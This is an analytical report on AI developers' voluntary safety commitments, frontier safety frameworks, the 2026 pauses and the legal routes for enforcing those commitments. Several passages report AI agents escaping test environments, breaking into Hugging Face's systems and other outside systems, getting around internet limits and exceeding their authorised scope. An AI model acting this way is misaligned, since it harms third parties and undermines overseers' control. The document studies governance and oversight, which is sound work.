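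Some companies rated themselves more favorably than Wang and colleagues did, and nobody had the authority to settle the disagreements. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models met its promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues counted only sharing that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce took credit for paying people who report security flaws, but did not state that the scheme covered its AI systems.

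Even perfect information about what the companies did would not show what the pledge changed, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the companies signed and scored no companies that had not signed. Their automated search covered actions from the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so they may have given some points for practices that began before the pledge. Every company described its models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers.

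The scores also seem to reflect a selection effect. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so the extra two months explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business practices better. The government had drawn up a single list for all the companies, including some that hardly develop models and had few weights to protect.

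The top six companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Membership may have led them to do more, or they may have joined because they were already active. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether it has changed what they do.

### The promise made at Seoul

The commitments companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific than the promises of 2023 and came with a deadline. They also repeated those promises almost item by item, listing them as "current best practices". The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

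Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes a procedure in four steps:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable.
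3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. If no safeguards can do that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The last step is a negative obligation like those in arms control treaties, but each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. Under the text, companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. Anthropic had produced nine versions of its framework by November 2026. A February 2026 version dropped the company's promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

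### Who published a framework

About a month after the deadline, *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, listed seven signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other eleven companies had frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft.

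Nvidia had published a framework by the end of March 2025, bringing the total to twelve. The total was still twelve in December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The eight companies without a framework included all three Chinese signatories.

The commitments required every signatory to publish a framework by the summit, whatever its models could do, so lacking an advanced model does not excuse a failure to publish. Some of the eight could still argue that they have nothing to report, because the commitments apply only to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and several signatories have never built such a model. That argument is more plausible for Samsung than for Mistral or Zhipu, whose main business is training general-purpose models.

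The Seoul commitments can have led at most nine of the other twelve companies to publish their frameworks, because three had already done so. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the commitments. The preparations for Seoul may still have influenced Google's framework.

The timing of the rest suggests that the deadline mattered. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the first half of February 2025, within days of the Paris summit. Six companies are unlikely to have chosen the same fortnight by chance, though they might have written something eventually because customers and legislators were asking similar questions. This timing is the clearest sign in the developers' record that a non-binding promise changed what companies did. The promise had a deadline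 and was easy to check, and a framework takes fairly little work to write.

The deadline had much less effect once it had passed. Nvidia was late, and no other missing company published during the rest of 2025.

### What the frameworks contain

The published frameworks are broadly similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that companies describe how they will test for severe risks, protect their models from theft, restrict dangerous uses and hold themselves to account. OpenAI's thresholds, for instance, cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can improve itself.

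A framework can lead a company to act. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds, so it tightened security around the weights and made the model's safeguards harder to get around. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a precaution. The measures also allowed the release to go ahead, so the case is little evidence of whether the company would give up a valuable model.

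Critics have found the thresholds too vague. An article from the Federation of American Scientists, included in METR's reading list, faults the frameworks for underspecified thresholds and for safeguards that are not cautious enough. Zhang and colleagues cite an Oxford comparison which found that the frameworks vary in specificity and generally ignore the established literature on risk management. They also cite the researcher Jonas Schuett, who argues that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially. If a company can interpret its threshold after seeing the test results, outsiders will find it hard to prove that it should have stopped.

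Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text that companies can use to show that they comply with EU law. Under the code, a company should base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its risks are acceptable, and assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. These provisions are largely similar to the Seoul text but more explicit about who inside the company is accountable for a decision.

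A developer without a framework may still test its models. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate commitments in December 2024 to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, found that only three of the thirteen Chinese developers it surveyed had published any results of risk evaluations. As with the White House commitments, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that publishes no results has tested its models.

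### Disputes over late and missing reports

The first public dispute began before the Seoul summit. Four leading developers had agreed at the British AI summit of November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, the news site Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Computer Weekly asked the British government about this and about mandatory rules, and officials replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

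Later disputes concerned model cards, or system cards, the reports on a model's tests and limits that developers usually publish when they release it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in what it described as an experimental release, and published the model card about three weeks later. That August sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

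OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish its model card until August. xAI had also planned to finish its draft safety framework by May, but the final version is dated 20 August.

None of these is a clear breach of the Seoul text, which requires "public transparency" about how companies carry out their commitments but sets no date for reporting on each model. Google and OpenAI could defend themselves by choosing a label for the release, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether the label was right. Even a non-binding text would have left much less to argue about if its wording had been more precise, for example by requiring companies to publish test results on the day a model becomes available to the public.

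### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets of commitments, did not sign it.

The Accord fits on a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

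1. Each company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It has to make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that somebody acts on them.

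The main advance over the 2023 promises is that each company agrees to let someone outside its management check its work. The weakness is that the company chooses and pays that person. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that the Accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standard or testing method, and does not require companies to publish the results. The Accord also leaves open what the board committee must do if an auditor finds something serious. It has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises the companies. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves.

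Many developers already had internal safety teams, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so that layer of the accord requires little new from them. The promise that models will not hack other systems is more demanding, because some signatories had recently failed to prevent this. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. But these companies also had other pressing reasons to fix the problem, including the risk of lawsuits, so any improvement will be hard to attribute to the accord.

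Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Accord has no thresholds and no promise to withhold a dangerous model. A company could monitor a model, find a serious danger, report it to the board and release the model anyway, as long as the board considered the problem fixed.

The text allows that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the companies say they are committed to the steps whether or not anyone requires them. If that is true, a law with the same content would add no constraint on these six companies as long as they keep their word, but it would also bind companies that did not sign.

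Apart from any effect on compliance, codifying the Accord in statute might protect its signatories from antitrust claims. The Accord commits them to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise concerns under antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, and report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A voluntary accord gives companies no clear protection against such claims.

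### The first deadlines under the Accord

The Accord contained no dates until officials met the companies on 3 December 2026. The White House then announced several, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. SpaceX attended the meeting on behalf of its subsidiary xAI.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
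| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls, including controls to stop models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

The Seoul experience suggests that dates like these can work, especially when there are only six companies to watch and the White House has announced the dates publicly. Hiring an external auditor will be the easiest milestone to check, because a company can name the firm. It is also the most likely to be a real change, at least for companies that had no such auditor before. The internal standards will be much harder to judge, because each company can decide what counts as the minimum.

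The promise on board review is weaker than the others, because a company that only aims to hold a meeting does not break its promise if the meeting is late. The companies also do not have to publish their audits, so the public may learn in January that a committee has met, but not what the auditor told it.

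## Do developers keep their promises when keeping them becomes costly?

Publishing a framework or hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer little, but it can lose customers, investors and staff if it holds back a finished model while a rival releases one. Only when a developer would gain by breaking a promise can we tell whether the promise constrains it, and the first clear tests came in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. From August, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their most advanced work, mostly without having promised to.

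### Promises that companies can rewrite

A company can change or drop its frontier safety framework whenever it wants. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that represents the company's public mission. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it does not need any outsider's agreement and need not give advance notice. A state leaving the Biological Weapons Convention must give three months' notice.

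Some developers have also warned that they may loosen their safeguards if a competitor moves first. OpenAI added a clause of this kind to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, on four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that the risks have really changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
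3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. The third condition also becomes easier to meet the more reckless the competitor is, because OpenAI then adds little to the total danger by being slightly less careful. If several developers reason this way, each can cite the previous one's release to justify its own.

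Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its use of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because it could apply even if no competitor had released anything dangerous.

Anthropic's current policy takes the opposite approach and lists the situations in which the company will match its competitors or hold back.

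| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
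| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic makes no promise to delay below that level. Above it, Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly ahead or if all its competitors are careful. It makes no such promise for a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, when it would lose the most by delaying. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table leaves out.

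Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, a weakness that reciprocity between states shares.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic wrote in its original 2023 policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that its safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy matched each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic meant the promise to hold whatever other developers did, although it had warned that it might reconsider if they did not follow similar rules.

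Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. For example, for models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, it recommends security that would probably stop even well-resourced thieves. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model.

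In place of the promise to pause, Anthropic took on several duties to act:

- It publishes a risk report every three to six months and explains in it whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.
- It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress.
- If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that competitors already create similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the report.
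- It must obtain an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out information that matters to the assessment. Since April 2026 it must also obtain one whenever the trust asks.

These duties are easier for outsiders to check and for Anthropic to keep than the old promise was. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company's archive of past goals, records that Anthropic finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards almost three months early. The work took research effort but did not require Anthropic to hold back a model.

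Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on advanced models. In a statement that Firstpost quotes, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

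The argument is serious, but competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders thought this amounted to breaking the promise anyway. Some concluded that developers' safety commitments were worthless, and others asked why any company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Defenders replied, correctly, that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. But it had presented the pause as a firm rule, and employees, customers and legislators may have relied on it.

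The timing partly supports the critics. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic reported that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. The old policy was therefore about to become more demanding.

Anthropic had made smaller changes at similar moments before. In 2024 it admitted finishing one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its stronger security standard to protect against theft by certain insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that run its models. About a week later it announced it was applying that standard to a new model. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt accused the company of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". Anthropic replied in its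 list of changes that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main danger came from users who got around the model's safeguards.

Each change may have had good technical reasons. But a company that revises a rule shortly before it becomes hard to keep will have a good compliance record however it behaves.

### Would a law or treaty have stopped the change?

If the same promise had been in a statute, Anthropic would have needed a legislature to change it, and until then it would have had to comply or break the law. That would at least have delayed the change. A statute would also have bound Anthropic's American competitors, removing much of its stated reason for the change. A treaty could have extended the rule to foreign competitors by requiring their governments to pass similar laws.

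By Anthropic's account, binding rules could have preserved the promise mainly by restraining its competitors, and less through the threat of punishment. This works only if the rules cover the main competitors and outsiders can see whether they comply. If a powerful rival stayed outside the treaty, governments would hear the same argument that persuaded Anthropic's board, and could repeal their laws or withdraw after the notice period. The treaty would then have delayed the end of the promise by a few months or years.

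Binding rules might also have changed what Anthropic promised in the first place. Companies already separate their legal duties from their voluntary promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European code of practice, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise deals with California's requirements outside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

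*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) describes this as a sign that Anthropic will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another "for real". A less cynical explanation is that the law uses its own definitions and the company wants to set out more than the law requires. Either way, we can't assume that Anthropic would have accepted its broad 2023 promise as a legal duty.

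The penalty for dropping the promise seems to have been small. Anthropic faced months of criticism, but investors valued it at up to $2 trillion on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. It may still have lost recruits or trust without this showing in its share price.

### The pauses of 2026

In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic held back in ways that were probably expensive. The table lists the main cases.

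| What the company did | Reported trigger | Did an earlier promise require it? | Length, and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models (August) | Its agents attacked another company's systems in July | Possibly in part | Two weeks. Its largest planned training run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments (August) | Its models had broken into outside systems during tests | No | Several weeks; exact dates unclear |
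| OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (September) | An agent in training got around limits on internet access | No clear requirement | Unclear whether it has ended |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Not clearly | No known release |
| Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of the next one (November) | None, according to Anthropic | No | Training due to start in January, six weeks late |

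OpenAI's first pause came after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an isolated test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also attributed the slowdown to concerns about security and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

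This is the case where an earlier promise is most likely to have mattered. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework called for halting development if a model reached the framework's "critical" level before the company had worked out suitable safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. But the pause came after the attack, and most accounts attribute it to the attack.

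The September pause was broader. During training, an agent working on a search task found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that users' images leaked as a result, and that other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a serious competitive disadvantage. On 1 December, Webtekno reported that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

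OpenAI was already short of computing power. In early September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because customers were using so much of its capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The shortage probably reduced what OpenAI gave up by pausing, because it could use some of its training chips to serve paying customers, though this doesn't show that the shortage caused the pause.

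The shelved release is harder to interpret, because OpenAI might have withheld the model on commercial grounds alone. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that internal safety tests had led OpenAI to abandon the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, described this the next day as one of the clearest recent cases of a developer slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and it could do real damage to a business customer.

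Anthropic's decision to pause the release of advanced AI models for six weeks is the best candidate for restraint that no incident forced. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company will use the time to move technical staff to safety work and build better protection for model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, so that AI systems do not improve their successors without human checks.

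Amodei called the delays costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought that six weeks mattered little to a company worth more than a trillion dollars, or that caution would protect it from something worse. OpenAI had also paused work on its best models that autumn, so Anthropic had less reason to fear falling behind.

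These pauses complicate the critics' case against Anthropic. In February it gave up its promise to pause, and then it paused twice in the same year. It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but that freedom also lets it resume whenever it likes, much as the Soviet Union could end its test moratorium in 1961. Anthropic's chief executive still opposes a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and arguing for slowing it instead (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

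### Letting evaluators inside

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

Evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which an evaluator cannot judge from the model alone.

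Anthropic began to act within a week. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic admitted that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or who should pay them. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access.

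The terms of METR's access show how far Anthropic has carried out its promise. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* notes that METR takes no money from Anthropic.

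Other evaluators get less access and independence. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Fear of exposing secrets has also blocked arms inspections. Anthropic's compromise is to hide the model's design and let evaluators complain about redactions. In his essay on Amodei's second article, thezvi praises both companies for making the pledge but thinks it has "not entirely survived contact with reality".

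OpenAI had not presented its own plan by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's September promise alone cannot explain its progress, because OpenAI made much the same promise within days of Anthropic and acted much more slowly. The White House Accord also committed both companies to outside auditors or evaluators two weeks after Anthropic's promise.

Evaluators could also make the conditional promises in these frameworks more useful. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said in late November that it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If METR or a similar body worked inside every leading developer and could publish what it found, it would be harder for any of them to justify loosening its safeguards by guessing what the others were doing.

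### Why did the companies hold back?

Incidents are the most convincing explanation for the pauses in August and September. The companies had made their main safety promises years earlier, and no publicly known pause on this scale had followed. OpenAI then paused twice within about two months of the Hugging Face attack. The frameworks may have helped staff recognise the problem and argue for stopping, but a developer with no framework would also have had good reasons to stop agents that were breaking into other organisations' computers.

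Legal exposure was one of those reasons. Unauthorised access to computers is a crime in the United States and can lead to claims for damages, whatever a company has promised about AI safety. A company that continued the same training after a known break-in would also find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. This gives a company a reason to stop its own dangerous work, but not to join a pause with other companies, which could bring an antitrust claim.

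Public pressure is harder to separate from the incidents, which caused much of it. Siddiqui describes resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers in the days before Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with competitors. Anthropic announced its November delay amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates. It published proposals for legislation the same day, and the delay made them more credible.

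Amodei suggests that voluntary promises could also have an effect through recruitment. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. If he is right, a company that drops a promise may find it harder to recruit. However, he offers no figures and has an obvious stake in the claim.

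The embedded evaluators are better evidence than the pauses that a promise can constrain a developer. Anthropic had sought control over what the evaluators could publish, so it probably would not have volunteered the terms it gave METR. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open during the talks. Its public pledge gave METR and journalists something specific to hold it to. However, Anthropic lost only some secrecy by keeping the pledge and did not have to give up a model.

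A harder test may come in January, when Anthropic plans to start training its next model. If its new safeguards are not ready, the July version of its policy will require a further delay only for a highly capable model, and only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors or if they are all demonstrably safe and more careful than Anthropic. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

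## Can a company's promise be made enforceable without a treaty?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no outsider had a legal right to stop it. A national law can create such a right without a treaty. Researchers have studied how much earlier voluntary promises in other industries achieved with and without outside checks.

### Promises in older industries

In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant owned by an American company's subsidiary killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The disaster badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the American chemical makers' association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes for areas such as pollution and plant safety. Members had to adopt the codes, but in the early years they reported on their own progress and the association did not punish those that fell behind.

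In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme had made its members cleaner. They compared the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government with the emissions they would expect from plants of the same size and type. After the programme began, members' plants improved no faster than other plants, and probably more slowly. Dirtier companies had also been more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

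The members' own records would have looked much better. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. A member could therefore truthfully report progress that it would have made without the programme.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, draws on these studies to explain why such programmes struggle. Poor performers join to benefit from the other members' good reputation (adverse selection). Members do less than they promised if outsiders can't tell (moral hazard). Companies that don't join still benefit when the industry's reputation improves (free riding).

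Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. After adjusting for companies' choice to join, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that the programme raised members' toxic pollution by about 16 percent but cut their accidents by roughly two-thirds. One likely reason is that an accident is expensive for the company that has it, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution.

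### What outside checks change

By 2002 the association had replaced its codes with a management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

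Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to police themselves. Those plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Self-regulation therefore worked worst for the plants that most needed to change, and Short and Toffel concluded that it cannot replace enforcement that deters.

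Certification alone does not ensure that a company keeps its promise. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply with the standard, based partly on how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected.

Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

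Factories were assigned to the new system at random, so selection can't explain that result. The result is a warning about the White House Accord of September 2026, under which each developer hires its own auditor. However, anyone with the right instrument can recheck a pollution reading, whereas two honest auditors may disagree about an AI model's risks.

### The main laws

No law yet sets a single point at which every developer must stop. The table lists the main laws that could hold a developer accountable for its promises.

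| Law | Who can enforce it | What counts as a breach | Penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A deceptive or unfair business practice | Usually an order first, then fines for violating it | Investigation under way, no known charges |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | Mainly the attorney general and local prosecutors | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, or a danger to the public | Court orders, and up to $2,500 per violation for unfair competition | Case against OpenAI pending |
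| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Failing to publish or follow a framework, failing to report an incident, or making false statements about safety | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January, no known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state attorney general | Failing to publish or report what the law requires, or making false statements | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
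| EU AI Act | European Commission | Failing to assess and reduce serious risks or to report serious incidents | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Requests for information sent, formal proceedings expected |

### When a broken promise is deceptive

The FTC can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, even if the company was free to say nothing. This is how voluntary privacy policies became enforceable in the United States. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order, with no fine, after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

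The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. In mid-October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each is more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC asked for marketing materials as well as documents on incidents and safeguards, so it is probably comparing what the companies told the public with what they did.

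California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.

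*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has not yet ruled. If Bonta wins, a developer that never signed a commitment will still face legal risk from its general assurances about safety.

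A court could also impose restraint that a company never promised. On 14 October eight states separately sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to children and other vulnerable users of ChatGPT. According to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, they also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. Such an order would create a real negative obligation, but it would bind only OpenAI, and it is only distantly related to the harm the states are mainly suing over.

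Laws against deception are a weak way to enforce a promise to hold back. California sued after a publicly known attack, but if a company quietly trained a model past its own threshold, there might be no victim to complain. A company can also stop misleading people by openly withdrawing its promise. In 2004 the FTC did prevent Gateway Learning from applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one, but a promise to pause training leaves no such data for the old terms to protect.

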